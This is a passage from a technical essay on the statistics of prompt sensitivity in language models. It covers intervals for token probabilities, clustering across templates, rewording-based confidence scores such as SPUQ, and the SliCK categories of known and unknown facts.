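*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports error bars for interventions on prompts about weekdays and months. The bars for months are smaller, which the paper attributes to having 1,584 values for months and only 294 for weekdays. With equal spread, that difference alone would make the bars for months less than half as wide. The bars for months are probably also too narrow, because the formula treats the 1,584 values as independent even though they are all combinations of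 the same twelve months.

### The range for a new wording

The plain prediction interval adds the variance of one new prompt to the uncertainty about the mean:

```
prediction interval = mean ± t * s * sqrt(1 + 1/n)
```

This gives 0.86 to 0.98 for Completion A and 0.46 to 0.54 for Completion C. For Completion B it gives 0.50 ± 0.87, or −0.37 to 1.37, which includes values impossible for a probability. More data would not fix this; even with 1,000 prompts, the interval would be 0.50 ± 0.72. The formula assumes a bell curve, but B's probabilities are spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. According to an author checklist reproduced in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), authors should avoid symmetric error bars that go out of range and should state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

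Cutting the interval off at 0 and 1 hides the problem but still assumes a bell curve. Quantiles don't need that assumption. B's probabilities in order are .02, .05, .10, .30, .46, .60, .75, .85, .90 and .97, so the median is 0.53 and the middle half runs from about 0.15 to 0.83. The lowest and highest values also form a prediction interval. If an eleventh prompt comes from the same distribution, it has a 1/11 chance of having the lowest probability of the eleven and a 1/11 chance of having the highest, so it has a 9/11, or 82%, chance of falling between the existing extremes. Reaching 95% this way would require 39 prompts.

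Another solution is to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which have no upper or lower limit. The researcher converts each probability to log-odds, calculates the interval on that scale, and converts its ends back to probabilities. For Completion B, the prediction interval becomes 0.003 to 0.996. This interval stays between 0 and 1, and its width correctly reflects that the next wording could produce almost any probability.

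However, converting the average log-odds back to a probability doesn't give the average probability. B's average probability is 0.50, but its log-odds average −0.11, which converts to 0.47. Both figures are correct, but 0.47 represents the centre of the distribution on the log-odds scale. The gap is small here because B's probabilities are fairly symmetric, but it can be large. Two prompts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001 have an average probability of 0.25, while their average log-odds convert to 0.01. A researcher who wants an interval for the average probability should therefore not calculate it from the log-odds.

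### Choosing a procedure

| Data | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities read directly after independent prompts | t interval | Can leave the range 0 to 1 when a few values are extreme |
| The same, with about 20 prompts or more | Percentile bootstrap | Too narrow with few prompts |
| Counts from one prompt, or one answer from each of many | Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval | Much too narrow for pooled counts from a few prompts |
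| Several answers from each of many prompts | Hierarchical model | Depends on an assumed distribution |
| Many prompts from several templates | Nested bootstrap | Unreliable with few templates |

For Completion B, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.76 from the t formula. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it treats the spread of these ten values as the true spread, while the t formula uses a larger multiplier to allow for error in estimating that spread.

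The percentile bootstrap's advantage is clearer when the data are lopsided. Suppose nine prompts give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.20. The t interval is 0.73 to 1.09, and the percentile bootstrap interval is 0.75 to 0.99. But if one wording in ten gives such a low probability, a researcher who tries ten prompts has a 35% chance of missing all of those wordings. Both methods would then return a zero-width interval at 0.99.

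Counts need other formulas. If 11 of 12 sampled answers begin with "Henry", the textbook formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/k) gives 0.76 to 1.07. For 12 out of 12 it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval instead contains every value of the true probability for which the observed share would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true value:

```
Wilson interval = [ p + z²/(2k) ± z * sqrt( p(1-p)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k),   z = 1.96
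```

For 11 hits out of 12, the Wilson interval is 0.65 to 0.99. The Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated directly from the probabilities of the counts, is 0.62 to 0.998. Its lower end is the true probability at which 11 or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the true probability at which 11 or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time, usually more, so it is wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval contains the true value closer to 95% of the time on average, but less often than that for some true values.

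If all 12 answers came from one prompt, these intervals cover only the sampling noise for that prompt. If each answer came from a different prompt drawn at random, they are intervals for the average over prompts, because each outcome then has variance B + W. Neither interpretation holds when several answers from each of a few prompts are pooled. For the token with B = 0.12 and W = 0.13, treating 25 answers from each of four prompts as 100 independent observations gives a standard error of 0.05, but the correct figure is √(0.12/4 + 0.13/100), or 0.18.

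*BudgetBench* (2026), a test of memory strategies for AI agents, describes a binomial interval (the family that includes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson) as a useful first check and prefers a paired bootstrap for comparisons. The researcher calculates the difference between two models on each prompt and resamples those differences, so the difficulty of prompts that are hard for both models cancels out. *BudgetBench* adds that an interval containing zero shows only that the sample was too small to detect a difference, not that the two results are equal.

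### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model treats each prompt's probability as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the centre and width of that distribution from all the prompts together. For counts, a common form is:

```
hits after prompt i      ~  Binomial(k, p_i)
log-odds of p_i          ~  Normal(mu, tau²)
```

The fitted tau describes the between-prompt spread after allowing for sampling noise, which can be large. With three samples per prompt, for example, the observed shares for the token with B = 0.12 would have a variance of about 0.16, of which 0.04 is sampling noise.

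The model also improves the estimate for each prompt by pulling it towards the overall average. In a simple linear version, the prompt's own share gets a weight of B/(B + W/k), which is 0.73 here, so a prompt with three hits out of three gets an estimate of 0.87 instead of 1.00. Messing fits a linear model with separate terms for questions, wordings and their interactions by restricted maximum likelihood, a standard method. The model assumes the wordings are interchangeable, so Messing requires every variant to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring.

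Bayesian versions add a prior, an assumption about likely values before seeing any data. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares five priors and finds that the choice matters most when there are few samples per prompt. Calculating estimates with the two most different of these, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.1, 0.1), gives 0.75 and 0.95 after two hits out of two, and 0.95 and 0.995 after 20 out of 20. Running the analysis under more than one prior is worthwhile when there are only a few samples per prompt.

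### False replication

Filling four templates with 25 names each produces 100 prompts but only four wordings. If one template favours the token, it probably does so for most of its 25 names. Treating the 100 prompts as independent is therefore false replication, and it makes the interval too narrow.

The size of the problem depends on the within-template correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between templates. If ρ is 0, two prompts from the same template are no more alike than any other two. If it is 1, the name makes no difference at all. With m prompts in each template, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor known as the design effect:

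```
design effect               = 1 + (m - 1) * rho
effective number of prompts = (total prompts) / (design effect)
```

With four templates, 25 names and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 13, so the 100 prompts are equivalent to about 7.7 independent ones. The correct standard error is 3.6 times the naive one. Adding names hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 4/0.5, or 8, with only four templates. Using 20 templates with five names each would raise it to about 33 with the same total of 100 prompts.

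Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small Qwen model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of them, varying the number of templates they came from. The table shows how much the score varied between draws and how often two kinds of nominal 95% interval contained the score for the full set.

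| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of score (percentage points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula contains only the number of problems. By the last row it was wrong about half the time.

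The correlation, ρ, was about 0.74 in this experiment. It is likely to be lower for several wordings of one request, because each GSM-Symbolic template is a different maths problem. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found a typical correlation of 0.04 between tasks from the same repository. The researcher therefore has to measure ρ for the model and prompts being studied.

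Rewordings of one question can form clusters too. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested models on 103 mathematical theorems, each in several equivalent forms. Errors tended to fall on the same theorems, so the share of theorems that a model got right in every form was about 9 percentage points higher than if errors had been independent. The 760 items therefore contain less information about average accuracy than 760 separate theorems would.

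### The nested bootstrap and its limits

The nested bootstrap takes clustering into account by resampling at both levels:

1. Draw templates with replacement, as many as there are in the data.
2. Within each drawn template, draw its prompts with replacement.
3. Average the probabilities, giving each template its intended weight.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

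If the same 25 names appear in every template, this procedure misses part of the uncertainty, because an unusual name affects all the templates. The researcher can instead draw templates and names separately and use every combination of the two, or fit a hierarchical model with a term for each.

No version works well with very few templates. Three templates can produce only ten distinct template draws, ignoring order, and the draw that repeats the template with the lowest average three times has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so if names hardly matter, the interval runs from the lowest template average to the highest. When template averages are distributed symmetrically around their mean, this range contains that mean only 75% of the time.

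In Qiu's data, the equivalent bootstrap for SWE-bench had 53% coverage with two repositories. With one, it had 0% coverage because every resample drew the same repository.

With three to ten templates, it is safer to average the probabilities within each template and calculate a t interval from those averages. If four templates average 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, the interval is 0.70 ± 0.34, however many names each template had. The interval is very wide because the researcher has only four observations of how template wording affects the model.

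Qiu also estimated the correlation, ρ, from 15 maths questions outside the sample and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. This brought coverage on the clustered GSM-Symbolic designs to between 93% and 98%. Smaller pilots were less reliable. With six questions, errors in predicting how much clustering would increase the standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20%. The correction also worked less well when the score was whether any of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, with coverage falling as low as 76%.

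The calculation is different if the claim is only about a fixed list of templates. If a researcher draws 8 of 10 listed templates at random, the between-template variance is multiplied by 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and it falls to zero if all 10 are in the sample. Qiu found that ignoring this correction led to errors of 13% to 35% in predicting how much clustering would matter. With the correction, the conclusion applies only to those 10 templates.

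### Estimating quantiles from a small part of the data

Running 100 templates on thousands of questions takes a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which runs a small fraction of the template-question combinations and estimates the results of the rest. The goal is to estimate the whole distribution of scores over a fixed pool of templates, including its quantiles. The paper suggests reading the 5% quantile as the performance a user with no prompting experience might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert might get.

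PromptEval chooses combinations by balanced sampling. At each step it picks a template from those with the fewest evaluations so far, then picks a question that the template has not yet had, again from those with the fewest evaluations. Purely random choice would leave some templates with very little data. The method then fits a logistic model:

```
P(correct answer with template i on question j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(theta_i - beta_j)))
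```

Here theta_i describes how well template i works, and beta_j describes how hard question j is. Features of the template's text can help estimate theta_i. The model predicts the results for the missing combinations, and each template's score is the average of its observed and predicted results. Sorting these scores gives the quantiles.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they had the full results. On MMLU, it accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full. The median was usually accurate after 200 evaluations, but the extreme quantiles needed more. This limits the method for studying the worst-performing wordings, which are often the ones that matter.

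The MMLU results also show that wording effects can cancel across subjects. The choice of template made little difference to most models' scores averaged over all 57 subjects, but within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 percentage points.

PromptEval would also work for token probabilities, because it accepts scores between 0 and 1 as well as right and wrong answers. It suits a study of many facts in many templates. With only one question, there are no others to learn from, so the researcher has to run the prompts. The logistic model assumes that a good template helps equally, in log-odds, on every question. The proof that the estimates converge on the true quantiles depends on this assumption, which covers only the fixed pool of templates, so the estimates do not extend to templates outside it.

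*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings an evaluation needs before its results are meaningful. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the evaluation is repeated under slightly different conditions, especially on small budgets. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises prompts with uncertain scores.

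*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias that comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. Suppose ten wordings each have a true probability of 0.5 of producing a given answer, and a researcher samples 12 responses from each. The highest of the ten observed shares for that answer will average about 0.7. The paper's method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the evaluation questions into two parts, using one to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. It then calculates an interval with a bootstrap over questions. A researcher who reads exact probabilities for a single question doesn't have this sampling problem, but the highest probability among ten wordings is still a poor estimate of the probability for a typical wording.

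### Checking the number of responses

Researchers can also determine the number of samples per question by experiment. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each question. For each task, they measured the fraction of facts that a model got right more than half the time. To check whether eight responses were enough, they took 1,000 bootstrap resamples with n responses per question and recalculated the fraction each time. At n = 8, the middle 90% of the results spanned less than one percentage point on all four tasks they examined.

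This is a good way to choose a sample size, and it needs no formula. But the narrow interval is for the fraction over all the facts, and the estimate for a single fact remains very uncertain. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, it will be right in at least five of eight responses only 59% of the time, so the researcher would often misclassify that fact. For five correct responses out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86.

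The fraction is stable partly because errors on individual facts average out over 2,150 facts, and partly because most facts must be well away from the threshold. If every fact were a coin toss, the interval would be about 3.5 points wide. A stable fraction can still be biased. Four correct responses out of eight count as a failure, so facts near the threshold fall below it more often than above.

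The check keeps the questions and their wording fixed, so it measures only sampling noise. Calderon and colleagues handle wording separately, counting a fact as known only if the model passes four versions of the question. Classifying individual facts would require many more responses. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a researcher would need about 65 responses to have a 95% chance that most of them are correct.

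## Telling confident predictions from uncertain ones

Of the three invented completions, B and C have the same average probability, and A and C have similarly small spreads across prompts. A rule for sorting predictions therefore has to use both the average and the spread.

### A rule with two numbers

Let the level be the average token probability, and let the spread be the standard deviation of that probability between prompts. One possible rule is:

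```
spread above 0.15                          ->  depends on the wording
spread 0.15 or less, level 0.80 or more    ->  stable and high (a confident prediction)
spread 0.15 or less, level 0.20 to 0.80    ->  stably undecided
spread 0.15 or less, level below 0.20      ->  stably low
```

| Completion | Level | Spread | Width of the 95% confidence interval | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.037 | Stable and high |
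| B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.525 | Depends on the wording |
| C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.025 | Stably undecided |

For B, the researcher can look for the feature of the wording that raises or lowers the probability. For C, further rewording will probably change nothing, so it makes more sense to check which tokens have the other half of the probability. If one of them is a synonym, the set of acceptable answers was too narrow and C may belong with A.

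The cutoffs are conventions, and the researcher should fix them before seeing the results. In the earlier Balfour example, "Henry" had an average probability of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.13 over 20 wordings. This rule classifies the prediction as stably undecided, but a spread cutoff of 0.10 would classify it as dependent on the wording. Reporting the average and standard deviation next to the label lets readers apply their own cutoffs.

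The level also limits the spread. If the level is m, the spread can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), apart from a small correction when there are few prompts. For a level of 0.99, this limit is 0.10. A token with a very high average will therefore always pass the spread test, even if a few wordings give it a much lower probability. Suppose 99 prompts give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.20. The level is 0.98 and the spread is 0.08, so the prediction counts as confident under the rule. Reporting the lowest probability as well would reveal the exception. The same limit applies near zero, so classifying a rare token as "stably low" provides little information unless the researcher measures its spread on a logarithmic scale.

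The measured spread is itself an estimate. With ten prompts and probabilities that roughly follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. This uncertainty doesn't change A's classification, but a token with a measured spread of 0.12 could easily belong on the other side of the cutoff.

### Why interval width is the wrong test

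A prediction can have a narrow confidence interval and still be uncertain. The model gives C's token only an even chance, but C has the narrowest interval of the three, so judging confidence by interval width would group C with A.

Whether a completion passes a cutoff on interval width also depends on the number of prompts. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05. Completion A passes with ten prompts, but with three prompts and the same standard deviation, its interval would be about 0.13 wide and it would fail. Completion B fails with ten prompts but would pass with about 840 if its standard deviation stayed the same.

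The confidence interval is useful here for checking the average against the cutoff of 0.80. A's interval runs from 0.90 to 0.94, so its average is safely above the cutoff.

### Scoring a measure of confidence

Studies of prompt variation often test whether varying the prompt helps predict wrong answers. Many report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is then 83 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

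Halving all five scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order. Calibration is a separate property. Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A method that gave every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.49 would have a perfect AUROC and poor calibration. The terms are easy to confuse because some papers, including the one by Cox and colleagues, label AUROC results as calibration.

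### Rewording as a check on a single answer

A prediction can depend on the wording even when each prompt, taken alone, gives a clear answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, asked GPT-3 "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" It answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is the older of the two. Over four rewordings it answered "No" twice, at 97% and 95%, and "Yes" twice, at 94% and 83%. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, "No" has a level of 0.61 and a spread of 0.46, so it clearly depends on the wording. Repeating the original question would not have shown this, because about 92 answers in 100 would have been "No". (Two of the rewordings begin "Is it likely" and "Is it possible", which strictly changes the question. The remaining two still disagree.)

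Their method, SPUQ, needs only the text of the answers. The researcher sends the original prompt and several altered ones, and the confidence score is the share of altered prompts whose answer matches the original answer. Alterations closer to the original prompt get more weight, which reduces the effect of a bad paraphrase. For long answers, a measure of text similarity replaces exact matching. In the Jay-Z example the score is 0.50. Across five models and four sets of questions, SPUQ had about half the calibration error of the methods that Gao and colleagues compared it with. The gains levelled off at about five altered prompts. That may be enough for ranking a large number of answers, but five prompts give little information about any single answer.

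Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, use a simpler score. The model answers ten rewordings, always with its most likely answer, and the confidence is the share of rewordings that produced the most common answer. The paper also gives a reason why this share could approximate a token probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and d is the logit difference between them at the average wording. Each rewording shifts the difference by a random amount e, and the model picks the first answer whenever d + e is above zero. If e follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on zero with scale s, then:

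```
share of rewordings that give the first answer = P(d + e > 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(-d/s))
```

When s is 1, this share equals the softmax probability of the first answer at the average wording, but the two can differ at other values of s. With d = 1, the softmax probability is 0.73, while the share is 0.98 if s is 0.25. When rewording has little effect, nearly every prompt produces the same top answer, even if that answer is only slightly ahead. Agreement between top answers therefore can't distinguish a stable probability of 0.95 from a stable 0.55, and a consistently undecided prediction may look confident.

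Yang and colleagues tested the method on three small open models. For Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the AUROC rose from 74 with the model's own probabilities to 85 with rewordings that made the question longer and more detailed. But the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 74% to 60%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the question's meaning, in which case part of the disagreement between answers would come from the prompts rather than the model's uncertainty.

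### Splitting the variance of sampled answers

Cox and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of the variation in sampled answers comes from the wording. It has four steps:

1. A model writes several paraphrases of a question, and the tested model gives k answers to each.
2. The researcher converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
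3. The total variance is the sum of the variances of these numbers.
4. The researcher splits the total into the average variance within a wording and the variance between the wordings' average answers.

Unlike entropy, this takes account of partial similarity between answers. But the split is easiest to see for a single token that each answer either begins with or doesn't. The previous section called the true variance between prompts B and the average sampling variance of one answer W. With k answers per wording and many wordings, the ratio that Cox and colleagues calculate is then approximately:

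```
ratio = (variance between wordings) / (total variance) = (B + W/k) / (B + W)
```

If the wording has no effect, B is zero and the ratio equals its baseline of 1/k, where k is the number of answers per wording. A ratio of 50% is therefore strong evidence of prompt sensitivity with 20 answers per wording, where the baseline is 5%, but no evidence with two, where the baseline is already 50%.

The main experiment used the first 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Cox and colleagues measured how well the total variance predicted wrong answers, and repeated each run five times. In the table, each result that uses more than one wording uses six.

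| Model | Questions | Total samples | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 6 | 79.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 6 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 12 | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 12 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Base | TriviaQA | 12 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2 Base | Natural Questions | 12 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 12 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
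| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 12 | 68.1 | 73.1 |

For GPT-3.5, six answers from six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers from one wording. Paraphrasing also helped more than adding meaningless tokens or changing the system message, and it did not reduce accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature also improved the AUROC but led to more wrong answers.

Llama 2 Base was trained only to predict text, while Llama 2 Chat was trained further on human preferences. Rewording hardly improved the base model's AUROC but raised the chat model's by four or five points, which still left it below the base model's. With two wordings and six answers each, the variance ratio was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions, against a baseline of 16.7%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the further training may make a model's answers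 depend more on the exact wording.

The variance ratios are weaker evidence for this than the AUROC results. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds 0.0001 to the variance between wordings and 0.0002 to the total. If all twelve answers to a question are the same, both variances are zero and the ratio is exactly 50%. Such questions raise the average well above the 16.7% baseline, even though the wording had no visible effect on their answers. A chat model that repeats the same answer more often would have more of these questions, and therefore a higher average ratio. With six wordings and two answers each, the baseline is also 50%, so these questions no longer distort the comparison. The ratios on TriviaQA in that design were 52.8% for the base model and 53.5% for the chat model, a much smaller gap.

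GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are also much less capable than current models, which may not show a benefit of the same size or the same contrast between base and chat models.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. The two rewording methods were SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, a 2025 method that compares the variation among the prompts with that among the answers. Both used the original question and four rewordings. The table compares them with two methods that sample five answers to the original question. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the sampled answers support the model's main answer, and semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy.

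| Method | Wordings | AUROC, average over four models | GPT-5-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | GPT-5-mini, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 5 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 71.6 |
| Inverse-Entropy | 5 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 71.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 73.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 74.9 | 69.3 |

On average, rewording had no clear advantage. It did best on GPT-5-mini, where SPUQ beat all the other sampling methods on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. The test used 500 questions from each collection, and GPT-5-mini got only about 60 of the TriviaQA questions wrong, so each of its TriviaQA AUROCs has a standard error of roughly three points. Methods that ask the model several times to state its confidence had the best averages, about 82.5. Inverse-Entropy had the lowest average calibration error of the sampling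 methods despite its low AUROC, but many of these methods need their scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before their calibration can be compared.

Paraphrasing did less well in a larger comparison. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested 16 models on six benchmarks. On all six, agreement between answers to paraphrases had an AUROC 0.9 to 3.4 points lower than agreement between repeated answers to the original prompt. The paper's own method had the highest AUROC on every benchmark. It puts a neutral sentence, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career", before the unchanged question and measures how far the distribution of answers shifts. Paraphrasing was a baseline, so Wu and colleagues had less reason to optimise it than their own method.

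The conflict with the GPT-3.5 results may come partly from the choice of baseline. When Cox and colleagues compared ways of altering a prompt, their single-wording baseline used a randomly chosen paraphrase, while Wu and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the original question. Any faulty paraphrases would weaken both sides of the comparison by Cox and colleagues, but only one side of the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

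For flagging wrong answers, repeated sampling from the original prompt is thus a serious alternative to rewording it, but measuring between-prompt spread still requires rewording.

### How much confidence in one fact can vary

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's confidence in a statement changes when the statement is rephrased. They took 34,000 true statements, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", and made a false version of each by replacing its object, for example "France" with "China". They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the model's internal state whether a statement was true. The probe separated true from false statements better than the other methods they tried, including asking the model directly.

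For each statement, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept those that passed an automatic check of meaning, about eight on average. The probe's estimate hardly changed across paraphrases for many facts, but its standard deviation reached 0.5 for others and about 0.7 for a few. Eight numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.53, so if the scores were on that scale, a value of 0.7 would mean that only two paraphrases were kept, one scored near 0 and the other near 1. Those few cases are therefore weak evidence, but a standard deviation near 0.5 means that the estimate swung between almost certain truth and almost certain falsehood.

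The probe separated true statements from false ones about equally well whichever set of paraphrases was used. Confidence in individual facts can therefore vary widely while the result for the whole collection stays much the same. The eight models tested, from the Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. The scores are not token probabilities, and some of the variation could come from the probe.

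Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern in the answers themselves. They tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on factual and mathematical questions. They used a model to write the paraphrases and two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. Human annotators examined about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had the same meaning. The researchers switched off sampling, so random draws could not explain the differences between answers.

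A stable benchmark score is poor evidence that any particular answer is stable. Average accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points when questions were paraphrased. But for some combinations of model and test, up to 23% of questions received a different verdict on the original wording than on most of the paraphrases, and up to 47% of question sets had conflicting verdicts. Rewording turned some right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones, and these changes largely offset each other in the average.

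### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Some researchers sort facts into categories by how often the model gets them right. The best-known scheme is SliCK, which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues created for *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a study of what happens when developers train a model on facts it doesn't know. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen solved examples of the same type. They gave each prompt to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and recorded its most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

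| Category | Most likely answer over ten prompts | 160 sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | None right | 36% |

MaybeKnown facts depend on the prompt in the same way as Completion B. For example, the model sometimes correctly gave the capital of Belize's Toledo District as Punta Gorda and sometimes gave it as Belmopan. The solved examples vary between these prompts but the wording of the question doesn't, so the model might still get a HighlyKnown fact wrong when someone rephrases the question.

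The categories predicted later behaviour. After moderate further training on other facts, the model answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, but fewer than 2% of Unknown ones. Using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown category less reliable, because more of its facts turned out to be answerable.

Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty about any one fact. If the model's most likely answer is right for all ten, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the true share of such prompts with a right answer runs from 0.69 to 1. If it is right for none, the interval runs from 0 to 0.31. A fact with a true share of 0.9 has a 35% chance of getting ten right answers out of ten, so HighlyKnown will include many facts that the model would get wrong on some prompts. The 160 sampled answers add some information about Unknown facts, but they come from only ten prompts.

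The categories also have the same flaw as a cutoff on interval width, because their meaning changes with the number of prompts. A fact that the model would answer correctly on 95% of all possible prompts has a 60% chance of being HighlyKnown after ten prompts and a 0.6% chance after a hundred. More sampling moves facts out of Unknown too, because that category requires every answer to be wrong. A threshold such as "right on at least 90% of prompts" would avoid this, and the researcher could give an interval for the share of correct answers.

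Later work has applied the same idea to different wordings. Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions that a model answers correctly for at least one paraphrase and the share it answers correctly for all of them. They interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't retrieve reliably. Both shares depend on the number of paraphrases, as in SliCK, and a single right answer could be a lucky guess. Calderon and colleagues' stricter test avoids some lucky guesses by requiring more than half the answers to be right on each of four versions of a question. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 took their SliCK findings into account and kept the examples used in later training consistent with what the model had already learned.

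### Predictions that are steadily wrong

The main objection to using stability as a sign of reliability is that a model can give the same false answer under every wording. In the earlier example, the model gives "Herbert" a probability of 0.95 after every Balfour wording, and the two-number rule would class this as a confident prediction. SliCK compares answers with the truth, so it would class the fact as WeaklyKnown or Unknown, but it would not distinguish a model that always gives one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

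Models are often wrong on every wording of a hard question. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are difficult for many models. About 40% of the question sets received mixed verdicts, so about 60% received the same verdict on every wording. Average accuracy was only 7.1%, so at most 7.1% of the sets were right on every wording, and at least 53% were never right. The share with one repeated false answer is lower, because the model declined to answer in some of these cases and may have given several different wrong answers in others.

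GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Wu and colleagues found a similar problem on SimpleQA across their 16 models. Agreement between answers to paraphrases was moderately good at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.77. But its calibration error was 0.41, meaning that agreement and accuracy differed by about 41 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues describe such scores as inflated, since the models gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones.

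*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions, and that several of the most consistent models had low accuracy. Consistency doesn't require knowledge, since a model that always chose option A would be perfectly consistent.

Stability and truth need separate tests. Rewording a prompt shows whether the model's prediction stays the same, even when the right answer is unknown, but testing whether the prediction is true requires questions with known answers. A researcher can first classify predictions using only the level and spread of their probabilities across prompts, then measure accuracy within each class. If 80 of 100 confident predictions are right, the 95% Wilson interval for that class's accuracy is 0.71 to 0.87. This estimate applies only to similar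 questions, and accuracy could be far lower on a test like SimpleQA.

Which errors to exclude depends on the research question. A study of how a model recalls facts should exclude wrong predictions, even those that stay the same across prompts. A study of how a model comes to repeat a falsehood should examine these consistent errors, because they can be reproduced under many prompts.

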